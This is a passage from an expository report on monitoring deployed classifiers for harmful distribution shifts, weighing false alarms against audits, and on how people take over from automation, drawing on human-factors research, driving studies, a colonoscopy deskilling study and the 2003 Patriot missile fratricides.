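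Suppose the second model correctly flags 7.2% of old cases as having a high error and wrongly flags another 1.8%. It later flags 20% of new cases. The method assumes that wrong flags still make up at most 1.8% of all cases, so at least 18.2% of the new cases have a high error. It raises an alarm if this figure, minus an allowance for chance, exceeds the old 7.2% by more than the tolerated amount.

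If the assumption about wrong flags holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. A shift towards cases that look difficult but that the main model still gets right would violate the assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests.

Across thousands of simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and about 11% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms depends on how common harmful shifts are. In this test, about 41% of shifts were harmful, so the method raised an alarm for roughly 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 2% of shifts were harmful, it would produce about four false alarms for every real one. On census data from different US states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

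### Adding a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, replace the assumption with a small number of labels. A second model guesses the labels of many new cases, and a few true labels correct its guesses. In the simplest version:

estimated error = error according to the guesses, on unlabelled cases + (true error − error according to the guesses, on labelled cases)

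Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 12% on unlabelled cases and 11% on labelled ones when judged by the guesses, but 16% on the labelled cases when judged by the true labels. The estimated error rate is then 12 + (16 − 11), or 17%. This estimate is right on average however poor the guesses are, but better guesses make it more precise.

The limit on false alarms therefore holds without any assumption about the shift or the second model, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the current stream. An organisation can't use labels from referred cases alone, because those cases were difficult for the classifier.

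In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and each method was allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a generous limit. The table shows when the average error passed the tolerated level and when each method raised an alarm.

| Task | Tolerated level passed | Few labels plus guesses | Same labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
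| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. On the noisy images, a monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. Most of the benefit over label-free monitoring therefore came from having any labels at all.

Both sequential methods test the average error since monitoring began, so they are slow to detect late shifts. If a classifier works well for 300 days and its error rate then rises by ten points, the average will take another 300 days to rise by five. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps.

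### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 2% of weeks, and a monitor detects 80% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. In 1,000 weeks there are 20 harmful shifts, of which the monitor detects 16. The other 980 weeks produce 49 false alarms. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are real.

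Reducing the false-alarm rate helps more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real from 25% to 29%, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 62%. A second test on a fresh batch can remove false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a harmless shift, since the shift will still be there.

The share of alarms that are real should determine the response. If a week-long takeover costs C and a week with a failing classifier costs L, taking over after every alarm is worthwhile only if L is more than about four times C. This assumes that the takeover prevents the whole loss, but people who suddenly have to handle every case may not manage that.

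### How false and missed alarms change people's responses

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. James Bliss and colleagues found in a 1995 laboratory study that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If operators did this with the monitor above and chose which alarms to investigate at random, they would investigate four of its 16 real alarms, and the system as a whole would catch four of the 20 harmful shifts instead of 16.

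Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on as normal when it is silent. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an imperfect alarm. An alarm that often missed problems mainly reduced reliance, so people checked the system more themselves. An alarm that often sounded falsely reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more.

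Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. This threshold is a poor guide when the events to be detected are rare. The monitor in the example is right in 947 weeks out of 1,000, far above 70%, but three-quarters of its alarms are false.

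The cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision alerts in US air traffic control, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real alerts or reacted to them later. Controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, and often acted before the alert sounded. An operator who receives an alarm about a classifier cannot see how accurate the classifier is unless the organisation labels some cases.

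Laboratory alarms also sound many times an hour, whereas the monitor in the example raises one about every 15 weeks, so operators could easily investigate each one. An organisation that ran the same monitor on 50 subgroups would get about three alarms a week, most of them false, which is closer to the laboratory conditions.

### Random audits as a rival

Regular random audits can also serve as the trigger. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power (an 80% chance of detection) and a 5% false-alarm rate, an audit needs about

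n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250 labels

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With 250 labels, the organisation would raise an alarm at about 33 errors, when 25 are normal. Detecting a fall to 80% accuracy would take only about 70 labels, but detecting a fall to 88% would take nearly 1,500.

Unlike the label-free methods, an audit needs no assumption about the shift, but its sample has to include ordinary cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewing only cases where an automated judge and a person disagree misses errors that two automated components share.

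An audit with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the label-free monitor has the same base-rate problem. The best use of labels may be to check the monitor's alarms. The table compares four policies over 1,000 weeks, including 20 in which accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

| Policy | Labels | Harmful weeks caught | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free monitor alone | 0 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
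| Audit of 250 cases every week | 250,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Audit of 400 cases every week, 1% false-alarm rate | 400,000 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Label-free monitor, with an audit of 250 cases after each alarm | 16,000 | 13 | 2 | 84% |

Checking alarms needs only 6% as many labels as a weekly audit and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses three more harmful weeks. The table also gives the label-free monitor an 80% detection rate for a five-point fall, which is generous because the estimators in the previous section often had average errors larger than five points.

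Label-free estimates still have an advantage in some situations:

- **Labels arrive late.** The bank can't finish auditing this week's payments until cardholders have reported any fraud.
- **The shift is fast.** A faulty software update can ruin a classifier's answers within minutes, and a monitor that tests every 200 cases could detect this within the hour.
- **There are many subgroups.** Auditing 40 regions separately at 250 labels each would take 10,000 labels every time.

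Even an audit requires a lot of labelling when positives are rare. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 70 labelled positives. If 1% of items are positive, a random audit would have to cover about 7,000 items to find that many.

### Responding in stages

Because an unconfirmed alarm is probably false, staff should start with quick checks. They can look for a broken data feed or a recent update, and label a random sample of current cases. At one case a minute, 250 labels take just over four hours. Meanwhile, the organisation can refer more of the doubtful cases to reviewers, if they have time, though this does little about errors the classifier makes with high confidence. If the labelled sample confirms that accuracy has fallen, people can take over the affected category, or the whole task if the fall is general. Where a few hours of errors could do serious harm, people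 may have to take over before the sample is labelled.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a full sequence from alarm to repair. To monitor a classifier that labels conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe, they added small models that estimate whether each label is wrong. They then mixed in a kind of harmful material that the added models had not been trained on, gradually raising its share from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5% and about 420 items of the new material had arrived. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without new material. A simpler monitor that tracked the classifier's scores detected all 100 shifts too, slightly later but with no false alarms.

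In a separate experiment, each alarm led to an audit of 300 labelled items, which the system used to retrain the added models. It accepted the repair only if performance on a check set of 300 other labelled items was within five points of its old level. Otherwise it tried again, up to four times, before escalating to retraining the classifier itself. It accepted a repair in 79 of 100 cases, but only 44 of those repairs improved detection of harmful material on the check set. Because the check set was small, its results had a standard error of three to seven points, so some of the other repairs may have passed by luck.

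A language model supplied the audit labels in these experiments, and no operators took part. No published deployment or experiment with operators appears to have used a label-free accuracy estimate to hand a whole task to people. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that sends individual unfamiliar recordings for review rather than handing over the whole task. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospital committees could review D3M's alerts periodically, but did not test this. The case for label-free triggers therefore depends on how well they detect shifts, as there is no direct evidence that they improve people's decisions.

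### Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming automation

If an organisation uses the same accuracy threshold to hand decisions to people and to return them to the classifier, chance variation in the estimate can make control switch back and forth. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy stays at 87.5%, and the organisation estimates it from 250 labels each week. With one threshold at 87.5%, control would switch every two weeks on average. If people took over below 85% and the classifier resumed only above 90%, control would switch about every nine weeks.

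An organisation needs evidence that accuracy has fallen before it leaves automation, but before resuming automation it should require evidence that accuracy is adequate, as the suitability filter does. Otherwise, a shortage of data would be enough to return decisions to a failing classifier.

There is better evidence for deciding when to resume automation than for deciding when to stop it. While people decide every case, the classifier can run in the background, and staff can compare its answers with theirs. At the same error rates as before, it takes about 280 labels to show that a classifier with 90% accuracy is better than 85%. People handling thousands of cases a day would soon provide that many. Their answers will include mistakes, especially if they are overloaded, so someone should recheck a sample of the disagreements. For fraud, the bank may still have to wait for cardholders' reports.

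### When the monitor is silent

In the 1,000-week example, the monitor raises no alarm in 935 weeks, and four of those contain a harmful shift. The probability of a harmful shift in a week without an alarm is therefore about 0.4%, compared with 2% across all weeks. But this assumes that the monitor detects 80% of all harmful shifts. Suppose half of them are of a kind it can't detect, such as a change in the rules, so it raises an alarm for only 5% of these and 80% of the rest. The probability of a harmful shift in a week without an alarm is then about 1.2%, not much lower than the original 2%.

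For example, after each accepted repair in Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, the system treated the new material as part of normal traffic and adjusted its alarm level. In two of five sequences, a later kind of harmful material then raised no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show whether the material had done any harm.

Operators may not learn to distrust a monitor that misses failures. The students in the 2007 experiment relied less on an alarm that missed problems because they could discover the problems themselves. Without labels, operators may never discover the failures that the monitor misses, and they can mistake a long period without alarms for a record of success. The flight-simulator studies of complacency suggest that people with other work to do will then check less and less.

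An organisation can reduce this risk by continuing random audits during quiet periods and displaying the latest result beside the monitor's status, for example "No fall in accuracy detected; last audit 12 days ago, 231 of 250 correct". This gives an operator more information than a green light.

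## Taking over the whole task from a classifier

When an audit confirms that a classifier is failing, people may have to decide every case after months of deciding only a few. Human factors researchers call the poor performance of people in this position the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is the cycle of checking the state of a task, choosing an action and seeing its result, and someone who only monitors a machine takes little part in it.

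### What people lose while a machine does the work

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe three problems with having people take over a task they have been monitoring. They respond more slowly to a failure than people who were doing the task, they may not know how to correct it, and they may have forgotten how to do the work by hand. The first two problems come from poor situation awareness, meaning a poor understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

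Skill was not the main difficulty in the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. According to Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the crew was highly experienced. After a late change of runway, the pilots entered "R" in the flight computer for a beacon called Rozo, which was marked "R" on their map. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned away from Cali. The pilots noticed more than a minute later and spent several minutes working out what had happened. They turned back towards their course while still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close they were to the mountains.

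An analyst who takes over from a fraud classifier similarly needs to know which payments the classifier has already blocked, what current fraud looks like and why the classifier stopped detecting it. Endsley also warns of "automation fixation", when a crew keeps trying to make the automation work instead of flying manually. A bank's data team could do the same by spending an afternoon repairing a model while the bank still uses it to decide payments.

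### Recovery in the laboratory

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five levels of control, ranging from people deciding alone to the program deciding alone. At the three levels in between, the program advised people, acted with their consent, or acted unless they objected. When the program failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide for themselves and had poorer situation awareness.

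These people could still report the facts in front of them but were worse at understanding what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the main cause was watching answers appear instead of working them out, not a failure to look. If they were right, a reviewer who reads every case but only approves the classifier's answers may also be badly prepared to take over.

A later experiment found that the amount of automation matters less than which part of the task people stop doing. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The study compared ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the students had to do everything by hand.

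When the system was working normally, students did best when they chose the targets and the computer helped to eliminate them. But students who had stopped carrying out the task themselves recovered worse after a failure. According to Endsley's slides, recovery was slowest when people had queued tasks in advance for the computer. People who do all the planning can therefore still struggle to take over.

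### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and correlated this ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every step towards more automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

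| Result | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened it when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance after a failure, three found almost no relation, and one found an improvement. The average effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03) only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect would be harmful. Because the analysis used ranks, an organisation can't use it to estimate how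 much performance it would lose.

The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. There the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This would matter for classifiers, because a program that blocks payments chooses an action, while one that highlights suspicious payments only analyses information. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The distinction is plausible but needs more evidence.

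### A dispute about professionals

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, so it was unclear whether the trade-off also applied to experienced staff. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and the study compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation. Crews dealt with failures about equally well at every level, and their workload did not fall as predicted.

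Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so laboratory results are a poor basis for predictions about them. After the simulator study, they concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of such systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this study had never failed. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system kept working and might well have helped crews deal with it. The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant measurements were, which an experienced operator could answer without knowing their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews it could easily have missed a real difference. Operators reported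 more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought the study had given these ratings too little weight.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. The first criticism is still hard to answer when it comes to takeover, because the crews in the simulator study never lost the aid's help, as people do when they take over from a classifier. The study is better evidence about professionals who use a working aid in an emergency than about takeover. It leaves open how well professionals cope without an aid, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the effect's size in real work is unsettled.

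The trade-off would also create a problem that gets worse as classifiers improve. Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls it the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely people are to be able to take over when needed.

### Takeovers in driving

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to resume control. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

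A driver who responds within three seconds may still need much longer to take over fully. Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take the wheel within a couple of seconds with either warning, but those with the shorter one braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before they steered steadily.

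Either the driver or the car can begin a takeover. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems about both kinds. Drivers switched the system off when they expected it to fail, when it braked or steered oddly, and sometimes when a passenger was uncomfortable. The system switched itself off in conditions such as bad weather or roads it could not handle. It also did so when it detected that the driver was not paying enough attention, which gave control to someone who might not have been ready to take it.

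The interviews are good evidence of why drivers switch the automation off, but not of how often they do so for each reason. Nordhoff counted how often words for a reason occurred close to words for switching off, so the counts reflect how much participants talked about each reason. The study recruited participants from online communities of Tesla users, and nine in ten were men.

Drivers can anticipate a failure because they see the same road as the car. Someone supervising a classifier usually has to wait for an audit or a monitor to reveal one, but can still take over in advance if they know about a risk. A hospital could have radiologists read every scan from a new machine for its first two weeks, and a bank could similarly have staff check every payment of one type after a software update.

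### Why the cause matters more than seconds

With most classifiers, a delay of a few seconds before people take over makes little difference. If sensitivity in the 10,000-item stream falls from 90% to 80%, the classifier misses 10 more positives a day, so an hour's delay adds less than half a miss on average. Even if the classifier stopped flagging anything, an hour's delay would add fewer than four misses. Short delays matter more in some cases, such as when a fraud ring sends thousands of payments through a gap in detection within minutes.

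The decisions the classifier has already made are a larger problem. A driver who takes over has no such past decisions to correct. Suppose the fall in sensitivity goes unnoticed for five days. By then the classifier will have cleared about 47,000 items, including 100 positives, about 50 more than usual. Rechecking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 390 hours. But if the team discovers that the fault affected only payments from one country, which make up 5% of the stream, it can recheck all 2,500 in about 21 hours.

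The cause also determines whether people will do any better than the classifier, and whether another program could replace it.

| Cause of the failure | Would people do better? | Would an earlier version of the classifier do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to the classifier | Probably | Yes, if the old version still suits the data |
| Broken data feed | Only if they can get the information elsewhere | No, if it uses the same feed |
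| New rule about what to block | Yes, once they have learned the rule | No |
| New kind of fraud that looks like ordinary spending | Only if they have other evidence, such as a call to the customer | Probably not |

If people take over before anyone knows the cause of the errors, they may therefore make as many errors as the classifier did. Someone should keep looking for the cause while others decide cases. In Cali, the same two pilots had to fly the plane and work out what the computer had done, but an organisation can assign the two kinds of work to different people.

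### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill while using a classifier comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

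The share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part or all of this. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, and there was no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. The centres also became busier. The number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas.

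The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than they had found without it three months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so a change in the patients or the working conditions may have lowered both later figures.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark to appear and searched less actively when there was none, rather than lost skill. That habit might disappear after a few days of unaided work, whereas lost skill would take longer to recover. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. But the doctors still did almost half of their later procedures without AI, so if the effect is real, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

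### How many people a takeover needs

At 30 seconds an item, reviewing 10,000 items takes about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight hours without a break. If the classifier normally refers 5% of a day's 10,000 items, the team reviews 500, which takes one person about four hours. Taking over the whole task multiplies the team's work by 20.

Suppose one reviewer has to work alone on the first day and decides 960 items, leaving 9,040 waiting. How quickly the organisation clears this backlog depends on how many people it can find for the second day.

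| Reviewers from the second day | Decisions per day | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,600 | Never, as it grows by 400 a day |
| 11 | 10,560 | 16 days |
| 13 | 12,480 | 4 days |
| 15 | 14,400 | 2 days |

Having 15 reviewers instead of the minimum of 11 cuts the time to clear the backlog from 16 days to two, because the first 11 spend almost all their time on new arrivals. If the organisation repairs the classifier in the meantime, it can use it to decide most of the backlog within minutes.

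Thirty seconds may be too high for ordinary items, because people usually get the difficult ones. If referred items take 30 seconds and the rest take 10, the whole stream takes about 31 hours, or a day's work for four people. An organisation should measure how long ordinary items take before it plans a takeover, because the two estimates of the total time differ by more than a factor of two.

Even with enough reviewers, results may not improve. When positives are rare, people tend to become stricter about what they report. The stricter of the two reviewers in the earlier signal-detection example would catch 69% of positives and wrongly flag about 0.6% of negatives. Across the whole stream, that reviewer compares with the classifier as follows.

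| Who decides | Positives missed, of 100 | False positives, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at its usual sensitivity of 90% | 10 | 495 |
| Classifier after a fall to 80% | 20 | 495 |
| Strict human reviewers | 31 | 61 |

The takeover would increase misses from 20 to 31 and remove most of the false positives. Leaving staff costs aside, it is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 40 times as bad as a false positive. That trade-off might be acceptable to a bank but not to a cancer-screening service. If the classifier's sensitivity had fallen to 50%, the reviewers would produce fewer misses and fewer false positives than the classifier. The comparison assumes that people perform as well as the reviewer in the example, but tired or unpractised people could do worse.

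### Taking over part of the stream

A full takeover is often unnecessary. The Tesla drivers in Nordhoff's interviews switched the system off for particular turns, junctions or weather and switched it back on afterwards. An organisation can likewise take over only the categories where the classifier fails. If it fails only on posts in one language, and these make up 1,000 of the 10,000 posts in the stream, people can decide them all in about eight hours while the classifier handles the rest.

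This works only if the organisation can identify the category. An audit of 250 items from the whole stream would include about 25 posts in that language, too few to locate a moderate fall. The team can draw a larger sample from categories a recent change might have affected. It should also keep auditing the items the classifier still handles, because the failure may be wider than it first appears.

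### Slowing the intake or lowering the stakes

Some organisations can reduce the number of items that arrive. An online marketplace could stop accepting listings from new sellers for a few days, and a hospital could postpone routine screening appointments. Holding items in a queue is a weaker remedy, since someone still has to decide on them later. Queuing makes sense if the team expects to repair the classifier soon and waiting does little harm.

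A bank can't hold all its customers' payments for a day, but it can reduce the damage from mistakes. It could temporarily lower the limit on payments to new recipients and have people review only the largest payments. One reviewer would check the 960 with the most money at risk. Small frauds would get through, so this approach suits failures where most of the harm comes from a few items.

### A simpler backup model

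A backup model can be weaker than the main classifier. If it can safely clear the easiest 80% of items, people decide only 2,000 a day, which is about 17 hours of work, enough for just over two people. The backup might be the previous version of the classifier or a short list of rules, such as one that clears small payments to recipients the customer has paid before.

The backup has to keep working when the main model fails, whatever the cause. Two models that use the same data feed will both fail if the feed breaks, and two models trained on the same past cases will probably both miss a new kind of fraud. A few rules that use a separate source of data may therefore be a better backup than a second neural network that is more accurate in normal conditions. The organisation should also test the backup regularly on recent labelled cases. Otherwise it may not find out that the backup is obsolete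 until a takeover.

### Practice sessions

None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis gave participants practice with automation failures before the test. Such training can change how people behave with automation, so the performance of staff trained this way might drop less than the participants' did.

Periodic sessions of manual work can test the plan for a takeover as well as preserve skill. The organisation could give 11 people a random sample of the stream for two hours, without showing them the classifier's answers. At 30 seconds an item, they would decide 2,640 items. The session would measure how long ordinary items take and test whether the review software can handle 11 people at once. Staff could also recheck the items on which people and the classifier disagree. The sample would contain only about 26 positives, so the organisation would need several sessions, or planted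 positives, to estimate how many positives people miss.

Monthly drills may not be enough to maintain people's skills. The doctors in the colonoscopy study worked without AI far more often than that, and their performance still declined. But a drill would at least reveal a decline before the organisation had to depend on these people.

### Adjusting automation to vigilance

Another approach is to keep people engaged before they have to take over. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a system that gives controllers more to do when their vigilance falls. The system estimates vigilance from eye movements and electrical brain activity, in which slow rhythms generally strengthen as people become less alert.

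Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated air traffic around an airport. Software planned the arrivals and sent most of the commands, and the controllers were to intervene only in conflicts or emergencies. In one scenario, the automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, it dropped to a lower level when the controllers' measured vigilance fell, and they had to do some tasks by hand, such as accepting each aircraft into their area.

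Vigilance fell during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive system counteracted this. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that brain and eye measurements, the controllers' performance and their own ratings all supported this result. But the experiment compared adaptive automation only with constant high automation, so it did not test whether manual work at fixed or random times would have helped just as much. It also measured how engaged people stayed while the automation worked, not how well they took over the whole task after it failed.

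Moderators and fraud analysts are unlikely to wear electrodes at work. An organisation could instead track how many planted positives each reviewer catches and, when that rate drops, give the reviewer a batch of ordinary items to decide unaided. This signal would be slow, because a reviewer who sees 11 planted items a day and normally catches nine would have to miss several more before the organisation could distinguish a real decline from chance. A fixed schedule of unaided work doesn't need this measurement, so it would be the simpler arrangement to try first.

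## Which findings from older automation apply to learned classifiers

Most of the evidence on monitoring and takeover comes from cockpits, control rooms and cars, where the automation usually followed rules that engineers had written. Researchers disagree about how much of it holds for programs that learn from examples.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that learned systems have the problems of older automation and add new ones. People who monitor a machine lose skill and awareness whether its behaviour was programmed or learned. Nobody can read a learned system's rules, so operators have to infer from experience what it can do, and an update may change that before they have finished. Many of its weaknesses come from gaps in the training data that even its developers don't know about. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a survey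 of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported more complacency.

The argument against applying the older findings to learned classifiers is that the conditions differ too much. An autopilot rarely fails, but its pilot may have seconds to react when it does, whereas a fraud classifier makes hundreds of mistakes a day, most of which can wait an hour to be corrected. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that laboratory results could predict how nuclear control-room crews behave, and content moderation resembles the laboratory tasks even less than control-room work does.

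Each finding depends on its own conditions, so neither position can be right about all of them. It is more useful to identify those conditions and check whether a particular classifier meets them. If it does, the finding carries over. If it meets them only partly, the finding weakens, and if the opposite conditions hold, the finding may reverse.

| Condition | Older finding or advice that depends on it |
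|---|---|
| Failures are rare | People stop checking and miss the failures that do occur |
| A failure is visible to anyone who looks | Checking more often catches more failures |
| Someone can state the system's limits in advance | Training on those limits tells people when to step in |
| People and machine err independently | A second check catches most of the errors that pass the first |
| The system's behaviour stays the same | Experience teaches people when to trust it |
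| There is little time to respond | People who have been monitoring take over too slowly |
| Operators have little training | Students' losses predict the losses of working staff |

### The Patriot missile system in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system is a good case for this test because its automation is a classifier. It tracks objects by radar and uses rules that engineers wrote by hand to classify each one, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

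Hawley worked with the Patriot missile system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him the system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misclassify something.

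During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's device for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second means of identification, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

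The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

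After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired. In April, Patriot nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's account, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. A battalion officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire, and the missile hit the F/A-18, which was in its path.

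The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In that account, people misjudged an aircraft, whereas Hawley says they were responding to a false target and that the officer never meant to order a launch. An inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

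The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy missiles by the Patriot missile system, amid 41,000 friendly flights. If Patriot wrongly fired on two of those flights, it handled 99.995% of them correctly, but two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and it recommended more operator control.

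In a 1992 paper based on research into earlier automation, Hawley had warned the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's recollection, but the official reports support the diagnosis that the crew was trained to trust a classifier in conditions it handled badly. The older findings applied to Patriot because the same conditions held: false targets were rare, the crew had a minute to decide, and its training had not covered the system's mistakes.

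### How rare and how visible errors are

A learned classifier meets the first condition for the items it clears but not for those it flags. In the 10,000-item stream, about 1 in 940 cleared items is an error, so the findings on complacency and rare targets apply to people checking cleared items. Of the 585 flags, 495 are wrong, so the research on false alarms is a better guide to how people reviewing flagged items will respond.

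A classifier's "failure" can mean a single wrong label or a rise in its error rate. One wrong label is almost no evidence that the classifier has got worse, so an operator has to find individual errors and also notice changes in how often they occur. The older flight-simulator experiments, in which the automation either caught a malfunction or missed it, tested something like the first task but provide little evidence about the second.

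Errors are also harder to see with classifiers, because a wrong label looks just like a right one, whereas a malfunction in the simulator showed on a gauge. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police incident logs, warns that a language model can be fluent, confident and systematically wrong, with little in its output to indicate a problem. To estimate how often each label was wrong, the researchers needed a person to review a substantial portion of the logs. They used a single reviewer, so their correction for the model's errors may include that person's own mistakes.

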